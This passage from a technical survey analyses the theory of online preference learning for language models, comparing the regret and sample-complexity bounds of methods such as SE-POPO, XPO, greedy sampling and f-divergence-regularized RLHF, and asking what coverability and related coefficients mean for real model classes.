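where P⋆ is the true win probability, y⋆ comes from the policy with the highest raw reward, y_t from π_t and y′ from π_sam. Theorem 4.4 bounds it, with probability at least 1 − δ, by order

√( d · T · log(T/d) · log(|R|/δ) ) + β · T · C_KL.

R is the class of reward models, d is the number of features in a linear model of win probabilities, and C_KL is the average KL divergence of the best policy from π_ref. R_max does not appear because the data limit errors in win probability, and regret is also measured in win probability.

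The proof splits each round's regret into the amount by which the best policy's win rate exceeds the predicted win rate of π_t, and the amount by which that prediction exceeds its true win rate. Because π_t maximizes the objective, the first part is at most 2 log(|R|/δ)/α minus a multiple of the squared errors on past comparisons. The elliptical potential argument bounds the second part in terms of the same squared errors, which cancel when the two bounds are added. The KL term covers the difference between the best regularized policy and the best one for raw reward. Over T rounds, the remaining terms are of order T · log(|R|/δ)/α + α · d, so α should be of order √(T · log(|R|/δ)/d). The printed theorem gives roughly the reciprocal, which would not produce the stated bound and appears to be a slip.

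### Replacing the sampler

Low preference regret against a poor sampler doesn't guarantee high reward. In the example with rewards 0, 9 and 10, a policy that always gives the second-best response has a win rate within 0.0001 of the optimum against the bad response. SE-POPO therefore runs POPO about R_max times. The first run uses π_ref as the sampler, and each later run uses the previous run's output, which is chosen at random from that run's T policies.

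Some progress is possible even with a poor sampler. Suppose the best response has a reward 10 higher than the sampler's response. The best response then wins almost every comparison against the sampler's, while responses whose reward is at most 1 higher win at most 73.1 per cent. A policy whose win rate is within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore give these weaker responses at most 3.7 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, it improves on the sampler's reward by more than 1. After about R_max runs, the sampler's reward is within 1 of the best response's on nearly every prompt.

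At that point Lemma 4.1 converts win rates into rewards. For a prompt with best response y⋆, and any y and y′ with r(y) − r(y′) ≤ 1, it states that

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [ P⋆(y⋆ beats y′) − P⋆(y beats y′) ].

The proof has three cases, and assumes R_max ≥ 1:

1. If y⋆ beats y′ with probability above 4/5, the two win probabilities differ by at least 1/20, because y wins at most 3/4 of the time. The reward difference is at most R_max, so the inequality holds.
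2. If y beats y′ with probability below 9/20, they again differ by at least 1/20, because y⋆ wins at least half of the time.
3. Otherwise, both reward gaps to y′ lie between −1/2 and 3/2. The slope of the sigmoid is at least 0.149 there, so no exponential factor arises.

Once the sampler is within 1 of the best response, no response can lead it by more than 1, and the lemma applies to everything the final run produces. Theorem 4.5 concludes that SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best raw reward after about

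d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε²

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. It requires the true reward to be in R, C_KL to be bounded and β to shrink faster than 1/√T.

The final error contains three factors of R_max. The lemma contributes one, failures that add up over the runs contribute another, and the third arises because a failure on a prompt can lower the reward by up to R_max. The error is therefore of order R_max³ · √(d · log|R|/T), so each run needs about d · R_max⁶ · log|R|/ε² comparisons. Since there are R_max runs, the total grows as R_max⁷.

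This count is probably pessimistic. For R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, each run is long enough to bring the win rate within 0.0001 of the optimum. If the best response has a reward 10 higher than the sampler's, at least 98.5 per cent of the new policy's responses must then have a reward more than 5 higher than the sampler's, but the proof uses an improvement of only 1 for the run.

### The preference-based generalized eluder coefficient

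The theorems assume a linear preference oracle, meaning every model's win probability has the form ⟨φ(x,y,y′), θ⟩ for known features φ. Linear rewards do not generally satisfy this assumption under the Bradley-Terry model, because the sigmoid is nonlinear.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues replace d with a preference-based version of the GEC. Write P_t for the win probability under the t-th reward model, and E_t for the average over prompts, with y from π_t and y′ from π_sam. The coefficient is the smallest d for which all sequences of policies from Π and reward models from R satisfy

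Σ_t E_t[ P_t − P⋆ ] ≤ √( d · Σ_t Σ_{s<t} E_s[ (P_t − P⋆)² ] ) + √(dT).

The preference SEC in the XPO analysis measures a different kind of error:

| | Preference SEC | Preference-based GEC |
|---|---|---|
| What the models predict | difference in reward | win probability |
| Class | policies, each paired with its own error | policies and reward models, in any pairing |
| Source of the second response | the reference policy | the current sampler, fixed during each run |
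| Form | sum of ratios of new to old error | one inequality between total errors |

(The coefficient of the same name in the SELM analysis measures errors in log-ratios of probabilities.) Because SE-POPO changes its sampler, d must be large enough for every sampler it uses.

The preference-based GEC is small when coverability is small. Chen and colleagues don't draw this connection, but the potential argument for coverability also applies here. Errors in win probability never exceed 1, and the fixed sampler contributes the same factor to old and new probabilities, which cancels. The coefficient is therefore at most of order C_cov · log T, with no dependence on R_max.

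The difficulty is that the theorem requires a small β. For R_max = 5, ε = 0.1, d = 10 and log|R| = 10, each run has about 156 million rounds and β must be well below 0.0001. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses on a circle, coverability at β = 0.0001 is already 251.

For linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model, d might still depend exponentially on R_max. At R_max = 10, Chen, Zhong and colleagues' bound on the eluder dimension of this class's win probabilities is about 30 million times the number of reward features. The preference-based GEC may be much smaller than this bound, but the SE-POPO paper doesn't calculate it for this class.

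### How much the polynomial saves

The table compares how the bounds grow with R_max, ignoring constants and the other factors.

| R_max | SE-POPO: R_max⁷ | Wang, Liu and Jin: 1/σ′(R_max)² | XPO: e^{4R_max} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26 | 55 |
| 5 | 78,125 | 22,600 | 485 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 485 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

At R_max = 5, SE-POPO's factor is about 6,200 times smaller than XPO's. It is larger than that of Wang, Liu and Jin's optimistic algorithm when R_max is between about 1.8 and 6.6, and smaller outside that range. But their algorithm has to search a confidence set, which nobody can do for a language model.

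Labelling errors limit the range that matters in practice. If labellers pick the worse response 1% of the time even in the clearest cases, the Bradley-Terry model implies a range of 4.6. At an error rate of 0.01%, the range is 9.2. Chen and colleagues have in mind tasks with very one-sided preferences, such as questions with a single correct answer.

### The experiment

The gradient of G requires fresh responses from the policy that is being trained, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They drop the term for y and keep

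E[ σ( −β log( π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x) ) ) ], with y′ from π_sam.

They prove that this changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the guarantee still holds for small β. Like XPO's bonus, the simplified one makes the sampler's responses less likely, but its effect weakens once a response is rare.

They trained a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three iterations, with a reward model as the labeller. The same reward model is the judge on the AlpacaEval prompts in the last column below.

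| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | MT-Bench | Average length | Win rate, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 36.10 | 8.28 | 2,257 | 91.30 |
| XPO | 38.23 | 8.21 | 2,346 | 91.80 |
| SE-POPO | 40.12 | 8.39 | 2,358 | 92.42 |

SE-POPO's lead of 1.9 points over XPO on AlpacaEval 2 is smaller than the variation between random seeds, which the XPO paper put at 3 to 4 points. Chen and colleagues also chose the strength of the bonus for both methods by performance on AlpacaEval. Iterative DPO has no bonus to tune, so comparing it with the other two is not entirely fair. Chen and colleagues give more weight to tests that use the same judge as in training, where the margins are smaller.

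XPO and SE-POPO both produce slightly longer responses than iterative DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, since lowering the probability of the sampler's responses favours longer ones. They expect the full bonus G to counteract the effect, but could not test this.

The trained version drew both responses from the latest policy and reset π_ref to that policy after each iteration. Its third iteration used no bonus. A separate test with iterative DPO supports the choice of a strong second sampler. After three iterations, the win rate over the initial model was 91.2 per cent when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4 per cent when one came from the initial model.

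### Later bounds

Li and Yan avoid the exponential factor by updating the comparison policy in every round. They compare a response from π_t with one from π_{t−1}, and the bonus rewards predicted improvement over the latest policy instead of over π_ref. For A responses, no prompts and β = 0, the regret is of order

( A^{3/2} · R_max^{3/2} + A² · R_max ) · √T,

up to logarithms. This corresponds to about (A³ · R_max³ + A⁴ · R_max²)/ε² comparisons, so the highest power of R_max falls from 7 to 3. But A is the number of possible responses, which makes the bound useless for a language model. Li and Yan leave prompts to future work.

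For β > 0, their regret grows like T^{(β+1)/(β+2)}, provided that π_ref never favours a much worse response over a better one by more than a factor of κ. At β = 0.1, this rate corresponds to about 1/ε^{2.1} comparisons instead of 1/ε². The bound depends on κ only through the factor κ^β, which at this β is about 2.7 for κ = 20,000. They conjecture that any algorithm without exponential factors has a slower rate of this kind. SE-POPO's 1/ε² rate does not contradict the conjecture, because its β has to vanish as T grows.

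The exponential factor has also reappeared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a measure of uncertainty inside the sigmoid of POPO's bonus. It is large for pairs of responses whose features differ from those in past comparisons. They assume linear rewards with d features, and their bound on preference regret is of order

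√T · log(|R|/δ) + e^{O(S)} · d · √T,

where S limits the length of the reward's parameter vector and therefore the reward gaps. The confidence radius has to cover errors in reward, which brings back the division by the sigmoid's slope that POPO avoids.

A second version of the bound replaces d√T with √(dT/γ) + √d/γ², where γ measures how evenly the comparisons cover the feature space. The pairwise features have length at most 1, so γ is at most 1/d and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T. The second version is therefore no tighter than the first, though Zhang and colleagues present it as a possible improvement.

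Their algorithm scored 41.56 on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.13 for POPO, with reported spreads of 0.60 and 0.71. On programming problems, where test cases decided which of two programs was better, it solved 62.5 per cent of the easy ones, while POPO solved 58.2 per cent. The gap was similar on medium problems and half a percentage point on hard ones.

The bound for offline data in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still has a factor of e^{R_max}. According to the paper, a 2025 analysis of the online setting moved this factor into lower-order terms, which matter less as ε shrinks.

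## Late 2024 to 2026: strong KL regularization and learning without an exploration bonus

Almost all the regret bounds so far grow like √T. From late 2024, a series of papers showed that regret can grow like log T if β stays fixed as T grows. Some of the algorithms have no exploration bonus, even though online DPO without a bonus can fail for exponentially many rounds. These results are compatible because the constants in the logarithmic bounds depend on β, in some cases exponentially.

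### Why regret depends on the squared error

The KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave. Near the optimum, a policy's value falls only with the square of its distance from the best policy π⋆. For a single prompt, the value of a policy π is exactly β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆), so its regret is β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

Suppose the learner estimates the reward r as r̂ = r + Δ and runs the policy π̂ that is optimal for r̂. For s between 0 and 1, let p_s be the optimal policy for the reward r + sΔ, so that p₀ = π⋆ and p₁ = π̂.

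1. Let g(s) be the logarithm of Σ_y π_ref(y) exp((r(y) + sΔ(y))/β). Its first derivative is the average of Δ under p_s, divided by β. Its second derivative is the variance of Δ under p_s, divided by β².
2. Since log(π̂/π⋆) = Δ/β − g(1) + g(0), the divergence KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆) equals g′(1) − g(1) + g(0).
3. Integration by parts turns this into the integral of s · g″(s) from 0 to 1.

The regret is therefore

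J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ s · Var_{p_s}(Δ) ds,

which is at most the largest of these variances divided by 2β. A constant added to every reward doesn't change the variance, so it costs nothing.

In the three-response example with β = 1, overrating response C by 0.1 instead of 1 reduces the regret per round from about 0.08 to 0.0011. Without the KL penalty, a learner that always picks the response with the highest estimate can lose an amount proportional to the error itself.

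After t comparisons, the mean squared error is of order log|R|/t, where R is the class of reward models. The regret of round t is of order log|R|/(βt), so total regret over T rounds is of order log|R| · log T/β. If regret were proportional to the error rather than to its square, the regret of round t would be about 1/√t and the total would grow like √T. The calculation assumes that the estimate, which comes from earlier policies' data, is accurate under the policies p_s.

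### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, gave what they describe as the first bound of order 1/ε for this problem. Their learner samples in two stages and needs about

max{ D²/β², 1/(βε) } · log N

observations, where D is a coverage coefficient of the reference policy and N is the covering number of the reward class. They also prove a lower bound of order log N/(βε) for small ε, so the second term has the correct order. Coverage adds a fixed cost instead of multiplying 1/ε, but the fixed cost can be large. With β = 0.1 and D = 100, it is a million times log N, and it dominates until ε falls below 0.00001.

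A second paper moved to the fully online setting. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, obtained regret of order log T with an optimistic algorithm. A short calculation in the proof shows what optimism contributes. The regret formula involves the policies p_s, which the learner never runs unless s = 1. If the estimate is at least as high as the true reward for every response, then Δ is never negative, and increasing s shifts probability towards responses with a larger Δ. The mean of Δ² under p_s is therefore highest at s = 1, and

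J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[Δ²] / (2β).

The right side is the error on the responses that the learner is about to write.

### Greedy sampling

In October 2025, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* removed the optimism. Each round of its online algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, and ask a labeller to compare them.
2. Fit a model to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
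3. Make the optimal policy for this model the next policy.

"Greedy" means that the learner uses the estimate without adjusting it, though the KL penalty keeps the policy random. The algorithm works with Bradley-Terry rewards and with general preferences, which Xie and colleagues had listed as an extension of XPO for future work. For general preferences, the last step computes the equilibrium of the estimated game.

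The replacement for optimism is a property of the policy class. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every possible optimal policy has the form π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(f(x,y)/β) for some f between 0 and 1. The equilibrium for general preferences has this form too, with f equal to the response's win rate against the equilibrium policy. It follows that

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β)

for every response. Any two policies in the class thus differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). The mean squared error under p_s is then at most e^(2/β) times the mean squared error under the policy that the learner runs, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

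To bound that error over all rounds, the paper defines its own eluder dimension. For a class 𝒫 of preference functions, the uncertainty about a new comparison z in round t is

U_t(z) = max_{P₁,P₂∈𝒫} |P₁(z) − P₂(z)| / √( λ + Σ_{i<t} (P₁(z_i) − P₂(z_i))² ),

and the dimension d is the largest possible value of Σ_t min{1, U_t(z_t)²} over all sequences of T comparisons. For the Bradley-Terry model, differences in reward take the place of preference probabilities. This is a sum of ratios like the SEC, not the length of a sequence, but it uses the worst individual comparisons instead of averages over policies. In the example with 10,000 prompts and two responses each, it is at least 10,000 for λ = 1, although coverability is at most 2.

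Theorem 1 bounds the regret for general preferences, with probability at least 1 − δ, by order

e^(1/β) · d · log(|𝒫|T/δ).

Theorem 2 gives the same expression for the Bradley-Terry model. The proofs in the appendix contain larger powers of the exponential than the theorems do:

| Setting | Constant | At β = 1 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, Bradley-Terry | (4/β) · e^(2/β + 1) | 80 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
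| Online, general preferences | (4/β) · e^(3/β) · (4e^(6/β)/β² + 1) | 130,000 | 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Offline, Bradley-Terry | (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) | 121 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Offline, general preferences | (8/β) · (e^(2/β) + 4e^(8/β)/β²) | 95,000 | 2 × 10³⁹ |

The online constants multiply d · log(|𝒫|T/δ), or the same expression with the reward class R in place of 𝒫. The offline constants multiply C · log(|𝒫|/δ)/ε, where C measures how well the dataset covers pairs of reference responses.

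The constants are larger for general preferences because the learner has to do well against its worst opponent. With a wrong preference function, the learner misjudges both the responses and the opponent's best reply, and the proof needs several more changes of policy to bound the error in that reply.

The experiments used simulated prompts with five features and six possible responses. Greedy sampling converged about as fast as optimistic methods but had slightly higher regret. The values of β were 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Standard implementations for language models use values between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026).

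### The exponential factor in the constant

Greedy sampling can also fail on the two-response problem where online DPO fails for about ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. This is consistent with the upper bound for greedy sampling, which contains the far larger quantity e^(2/β).

Optimism gives a much smaller constant. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses an optimistic algorithm whose regret under the usual KL penalty is of order d · log(|R|T/δ)/β. The steps in the proof sketch give a constant of 16e, or about 43.

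The next table compares the two logarithmic bounds with the √(d · T · log(|R|T/δ)) bound. It assumes a reward range of 1, T = 10 million rounds, d = 10 and log(|R|/δ) = 10. The √T column leaves out constants.

| β | Greedy, log T | Optimistic, log T | Optimistic, √T | Smaller of greedy and √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000 | 11,000 | 51,000 | greedy |
| 0.1 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 114,000 | 51,000 | √T |
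| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁹² | 1.1 million | 51,000 | √T |

Regret over these ten million rounds cannot exceed 20 million, so the greedy bound is vacuous for the two smaller values of β. It falls below the √T bound after about 1.6 million rounds at β = 1, but only after about 2 × 10²⁴ rounds at β = 0.1. The optimistic logarithmic bound falls below the √T bound after about 50 million rounds at β = 0.1 and 6 billion at β = 0.01.

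The greedy sampling paper leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small change to the two-response problem suggests that some such factor is. Let the rewards be 1 and 0, and let π_ref give the good response with probability e^(−1/β). The class contains the true reward and a rival that gives both responses a reward of 0, for which π_ref is optimal. The best policy's value is about 0.69β higher than the value of π_ref. With probability of about 37 per cent, the good response does not appear in the first ½ · e^(1/β) rounds. If the learner breaks ties in favour of the rival, its regret over these rounds is about

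0.35 · β · e^(1/β),

which is 760 for β = 0.1 and about 10⁴¹ for β = 0.01. The class has only two models, and its eluder dimension grows only logarithmically with T. So the constant for greedy sampling has to grow like e^(1/β), up to powers of β, while the proven one grows like e^(2/β).

XPO starts from π_ref and avoids the failure in Xie and colleagues' result, so Kim and colleagues describe that result too broadly when they call it a limit on any learner that starts from π_ref.

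### Coverage that improves during training

Kim and colleagues study online DPO in large batches. In each iteration, the current policy generates both responses, and the learner minimizes the DPO loss on the newest batch. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences and policies of the form π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩), where the features have length at most 1 and θ has length at most B. The vector θ is the reward parameter divided by β, so for rewards of a fixed size, B is of order 1/β.

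In their analysis, a policy covers the target π⋆ with coefficient C if the variance of every linear function of the features under π⋆ is at most C times its variance under the policy. When the policy's parameter is within distance r of the target's, C is at most e^(2r), and it approaches 1 as r shrinks. Each batch that brings the policy closer to the target therefore makes the next batch more informative. If each batch has more than order C_B comparisons, where C_B is the largest coefficient within distance B, the distance to the target shrinks by a constant factor in every iteration.

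To bring θ within ε of the target, this method needs about

max{ B²/ε², C_B · log(B/ε) }

comparisons, while any method that uses only responses from π_ref needs at least order C_B/ε² in the worst case. (The first expression leaves out factors for the number of features and for their smallest variance under π⋆, which has to be positive.) With B = 10, C_B = e^10 and ε = 0.1, the figures are about 100,000 and 2.2 million.

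Kim and colleagues measure ε in parameters, and the resulting error in value is at most βε². With B = 1/β, the term B²/ε² is then of order 1/(β × value error), which matches the order of Zhao and colleagues' lower bound. Online DPO thus reaches the fast rate after an initial phase whose length is proportional to C_B. C_B can be polynomial in B, but Kim and colleagues show that it reaches order e^B in a bandit problem. e^B is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01, which makes the initial phase too long to complete in practice at the smaller β.

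The analysis also suggests that if coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches the target, training needs large batches of labels at the beginning, smaller ones in the middle, and a large one at the end.

A modified sampler avoids the initial phase. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, which the learner computes before training to ensure that every feature direction is measured adequately. Two rounds of order d/(β²ε²) comparisons are then enough to reach parameter error ε, where d is the number of features and the error is weighted by the variance of the features under π⋆. In the two-response problem, this distribution would often sample the rare response. But computing it requires optimizing over all possible responses to each prompt, which is infeasible for a language model.

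### Other regularizers

Two of the 2026 papers study whether logarithmic regret depends on the exact formula for the KL-optimal policy. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, from February, replaces KL with any strongly convex penalty and allows cyclic preferences. Its preference model sets the probability that y beats y′ to μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)), where μ is a function such as the sigmoid and Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric d × d matrix of rank at most 2r.

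The learner plays the equilibrium for its estimate of Θ. Write X for the amount by which its worst opponent beats it, and q for the root mean square of its estimation error. The proof has three steps:

1. In the estimated game, no opponent beats the learner's policy. X is therefore at most the difference between the true and the estimated game when the learner faces its worst opponent.
2. Up to a smaller term in q², this difference is at most q times the distance between the two players' policies, because the errors cancel when both use the same policy.
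3. Strong convexity limits this distance to order √(X/β). So X is at most of order q · √(X/β), and solving for X gives a bound of order q²/β.

The argument never changes from one policy to another through a likelihood ratio, so it produces no exponential factor. Instead, the regret bound relies on an assumption about how well the features cover all directions, with a constant C_min > 0 that depends on the available responses. Greedy sampling then has regret of order

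min{ d⁴ · (log T)²/(β · C_min), d² · √(T/C_min) },

up to logarithmic factors. A second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret is of order √(rT/β)/C_min² or r^(1/3) · T^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3), whichever is smaller. These rates are slower in T, but they depend on the rank instead of the number of features, so they suit problems with many features.

Wu and colleagues, in May, consider f-divergences, which replace the KL penalty with the average of f(π/π_ref) under the reference policy for some convex function f. KL itself corresponds to f(x) = x log x. Their optimistic algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and adds a bonus to the fitted reward. Its regret is of order

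C_f · d · log(|R|T/δ)/β.

They define C_f through the inverse of the derivative of f. The definition is equivalent to the largest value of 1/(x · f″(x)), where x runs over the likelihood ratios π/π_ref of the possible optimal policies:

| Penalty | f(x) | 1/(x · f″(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| KL as used in RLHF | x log x | 1 |
| KL plus chi-squared | x log x + (x − 1)² | 1/(1 + 2x) |
| Jensen-Shannon | x log x − (x + 1) log((x + 1)/2) | 1 + x |
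| Forward KL | −log x | x |

The logarithm in T is the same for all four, but the constants can be very different. Suppose β = 0.1 and the only response with reward 1 has a reference probability of one in a million, while all others have reward 0. Under forward KL, the optimal policy raises that response's probability by a factor of about 900,000, so C_f is at least 900,000. With the usual KL penalty, C_f is 1, and adding a chi-squared term lowers it further. The theorem excludes the pure chi-squared penalty and total variation, for which the formula for the optimal policy does not hold.

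The bonus requires optimizing over the reward class in every round. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, which derives its sampling rule from the derivative of f instead of computing the uncertainty. They prove that the value of its final policy is within order 1/T of the best.

### Identifying only the best response

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures the reward lost by always giving the response that the fitted model ranks highest. It uses this in place of KL-regularized regret, which is zero only if the whole distribution over responses is right. The rival in the three-response example loses no reward by this measure, because it still ranks C first.

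By this measure, the total regret of greedy online RLHF stays bounded however long training continues. With a fixed dataset of comparisons between reference responses, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Kang assumes that the class of reward models is compact and that, under every model in it, the best response beats every other by a minimum margin. Because of this margin, a fitted model that is accurate enough ranks the right response first, and the loss is then exactly zero. A language model can write many near-copies of its best response, so any such margin would be tiny unless one treats them as the same response.

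For pairwise comparisons, the constant in Kang's online bound is again exponential, growing like e^(8b/β), where b is the largest absolute reward after centring. For b = 1/2 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The offline bound has no such factor because the data come directly from π_ref. But the offline bound depends on how much worse a wrong model fits comparisons of reference responses, and this difference is small if π_ref rarely gives the best response.

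Kang tested the idea in the linear simulation from the greedy sampling paper, with β between 1/3 and 1. Cumulative loss stopped growing after about 100 of 200 rounds. Kang notes that the fitted class violates the margin assumption because it includes a model that rates all responses equally.

### Could coverability replace the eluder dimension?

The bounds for greedy sampling and for f-divergences both contain an eluder-type dimension, which Xie and colleagues had avoided through coverability and the SEC. For greedy sampling with Bradley-Terry rewards, the dimension is unnecessary if one accepts the factor e^(2/β). Every policy p_s in the regret formula gives each response at most e^(2/β) times the probability that any earlier policy gave it. The fit to past data limits the squared error summed over t − 1 earlier rounds to order log(|R|T/δ). The mean squared error under p_s is therefore at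 most of order

e^(2/β) · log(|R|T/δ)/(t − 1),

and adding up the rounds gives regret of order e^(2/β) · log(|R|T/δ) · log T/β. The factor log T has replaced d.

The offline theorem in the greedy sampling paper gives a similar result. If all comparisons are between reference responses, C is 1 and the bound has no eluder dimension. The guarantee for greedy sampling is therefore hardly better than that for a learner that samples only from π_ref and fits one model at the end.

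For optimistic algorithms, whose constants are only linear in 1/β, the replacement is harder. Coverability and the SEC control the average error under a new policy, but logarithmic regret requires control of the mean squared error. The difference matters when errors are rare. Suppose there are N equally likely prompts with two responses each. Policy i gives the first response only to prompt i, and model i is off by 1 on that response and correct everywhere else. Run each policy N times in a row with its own model. The accumulated error on old data stays below 1, but the mean squared error is 1/N in every round, which adds up to N = √T over T = N² rounds. Coverability is at most 2, and this sequence contributes only 1 to the SEC, since the squared average error in each round is 1/N². A bound that used only coverability to control the sum of mean squared errors would therefore return to the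 √T rate.

A second obstacle is the step from p_s to the learner's own policy, which requires an estimate that is too high for every response. The bonus of Wu and colleagues provides this because it measures uncertainty separately for each pair of responses. The optimism in GOLF and XPO applies only to the best achievable value, and their estimates may be too low for many individual responses.

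## 2024 to 2026: what the conditions require of a language-model class

A bound of order d · log|Π| / ε² helps a developer only if d is small for their language model. The five coefficients constrain different things, so different properties of the model would make each one small.

| Coefficient | What it constrains | Averages over prompts? | Effect of a smaller β | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
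| Eluder dimension | reward functions or preference probabilities | no | none, for a fixed reward class | exponential for one ReLU unit with a bias |
| DEC | full models of the feedback (for text, comparison functions) | yes, if decisions are policies | none in its definition | also implies exponential regret for such a unit |
| Coverability | policies | yes | can rise, up to e^(V_max/β) | depends only on the probabilities the network can produce |
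| SEC | policies together with reward errors | yes | can rise, but stays near d for d linear features | small if coverability or the eluder dimension is small |
| GEC | hypotheses with their own policies, a loss and an exploration rule | yes | depends on the loss and the policies | small, for squared errors, if the SEC is small |

The eluder dimension would be small if rewards depended on a few known features. The DEC would also be small if a few comparisons, even of poor responses, revealed which responses are best. A small GEC may require the developer to know which comparisons those are.

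Coverability ignores rewards and treats all strings as unrelated, which matters for text because the same thing can be said in many ways. Suppose 1,000 policies all answer a prompt correctly, each in its own words. Coverability is then 1,000. But if each reward model gives all the wordings the same score, any error it makes on one wording also applies to the rest, and the SEC over 1,000 rounds is at most about 8.5.

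### Three policy classes

| Policy class | Coverability | SEC |
|---|---|---|
| 64 fixed checkpoints | at most 64 | at most of order 64 · log T |
| Log-linear policies on d features | up to the number of responses | of order d, up to logarithms |
| A network that can write any 20-token response | about 10⁹⁴, or e^(V_max/β) if that is smaller | can be as large as coverability |

Coverability, d, never exceeds the number of policies, so it is at most 64 for the checkpoints. With d = 64, log|Π| = 4.2 and ε = 0.1, d · log|Π| / ε² is about 26,600 comparisons, leaving out constants, logarithms in T and the reward range. Testing each checkpoint separately would take about as many. The theory gives a lower figure only if the checkpoints overlap. If none of them gives any response more than three times its average probability across the 64, coverability is at most 3 and the figure drops to about 1,250.

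A developer could measure this overlap. Write π̄ for the average of the 64 policies. Coverability is then equal to

E[ max_i π_i(y|x) / π̄(y|x) ], with y from π̄.

The ratio lies between 1 and 64, so 1,000 sampled responses, each scored by all 64 checkpoints, give an estimate with a standard error of at most 1. The same calculation on the checkpoints of a finished training run gives a coefficient for that run in hindsight, because the maximum in the potential argument has to cover only the policies that the algorithm actually ran. A run with three large batches would be largely uninformative, because all three could fall within the burn-in period. The calculation does not extend to the class of all policies that a network could represent, because the maximum would then run over all settings of the network's weights.

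The second class contains the policies π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β). As with the thousand responses on a circle, coverability can approach the number of responses as β falls, while the SEC stays near d. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) point out that such policies can describe a language model with only its last layer trainable. They also cite some evidence that post-training a whole network behaves similarly.

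Even then, d is large. A last layer that connects 4,096 hidden units to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 205 million weights, each with its own feature. At XPO's rate of d²/ε², ε = 0.1 would require about 4 × 10¹⁸ comparisons. The effective number of features may be much lower if the features of real responses lie close to a few directions, because the determinant in the elliptical potential argument then grows slowly.

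The third class has 50,000²⁰ possible responses, or about 10⁹⁴. If the network can put nearly all its probability on any one of them, coverability is also about 10⁹⁴. XPO's assumption on log(π/π_ref) limits coverability to e^(V_max/β). For log-linear policies, Xie and colleagues expect V_max to be at most on the order of the reward range. With V_max = 1, the limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. Below β = 0.0046, the limit exceeds the number of responses, so it has no effect.

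The bound also grows with the size of the policy class. A class with a billion 16-bit weights has log|Π| of about 11 billion, so a coverability of 22,000 still gives a bound of about 2 × 10¹⁶ comparisons at ε = 0.1.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

The limit e^(V_max/β) suggests that training might need less exploration if it stays close to a good pretrained model. A slightly finer calculation shows when this helps. No policy can give a response a probability above 1, or above e^(V_max/β) times its reference probability. For each prompt, the sum in the formula for coverability is therefore at most

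Σ_y min{ 1, e^(V_max/β) · π_ref(y|x) }.

Suppose π_ref gives 99 per cent of its probability to 50 responses and spreads the remaining 1 per cent over very many others. With V_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the sum is at most 50 + 0.01 · 22,026, or about 270. If π_ref spreads all its probability over responses that are each very unlikely, the sum can reach 22,026. Prompts with short, predictable answers therefore contribute little to coverability, and open-ended prompts can dominate the average.

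Staying close to π_ref also limits what training can discover. To make a response with a reference probability of one in a million common, a policy must raise its probability by a factor of nearly a million. If all other responses are equally rare, the upper limit on coverability is also about a million, which is the average number of draws from π_ref needed to see the response by chance. If 50 common responses hold 99 per cent of the probability and 10,000 equally rare ones share the rest, the limit is only 10,050. Deliberate exploration can then gain a factor of about 100 over sampling from π_ref, because it does not keep drawing the common responses.

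The feature-based coverage of Kim and colleagues is a milder requirement because it treats different wordings with the same features as equivalent. It never exceeds the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities and can be far smaller. Like the formula above, it explains how closeness could help, but it doesn't show empirically that real training benefits.

### Sharpening a model with its own probabilities

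Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, tested the SEC condition on a task they call sharpening, which needs no human labels. Sharpening trains a model to give the response to which it already assigns the highest probability. That response can be hard to find because it need not start with the most likely tokens. The reward is log π_base(y|x), where π_base is the model before sharpening and also the reference policy. The best KL-regularized policy is proportional to π_base raised to the power 1 + 1/β. If three responses have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and β = 0.1, this policy gives the first response 99.6 per cent of the time.

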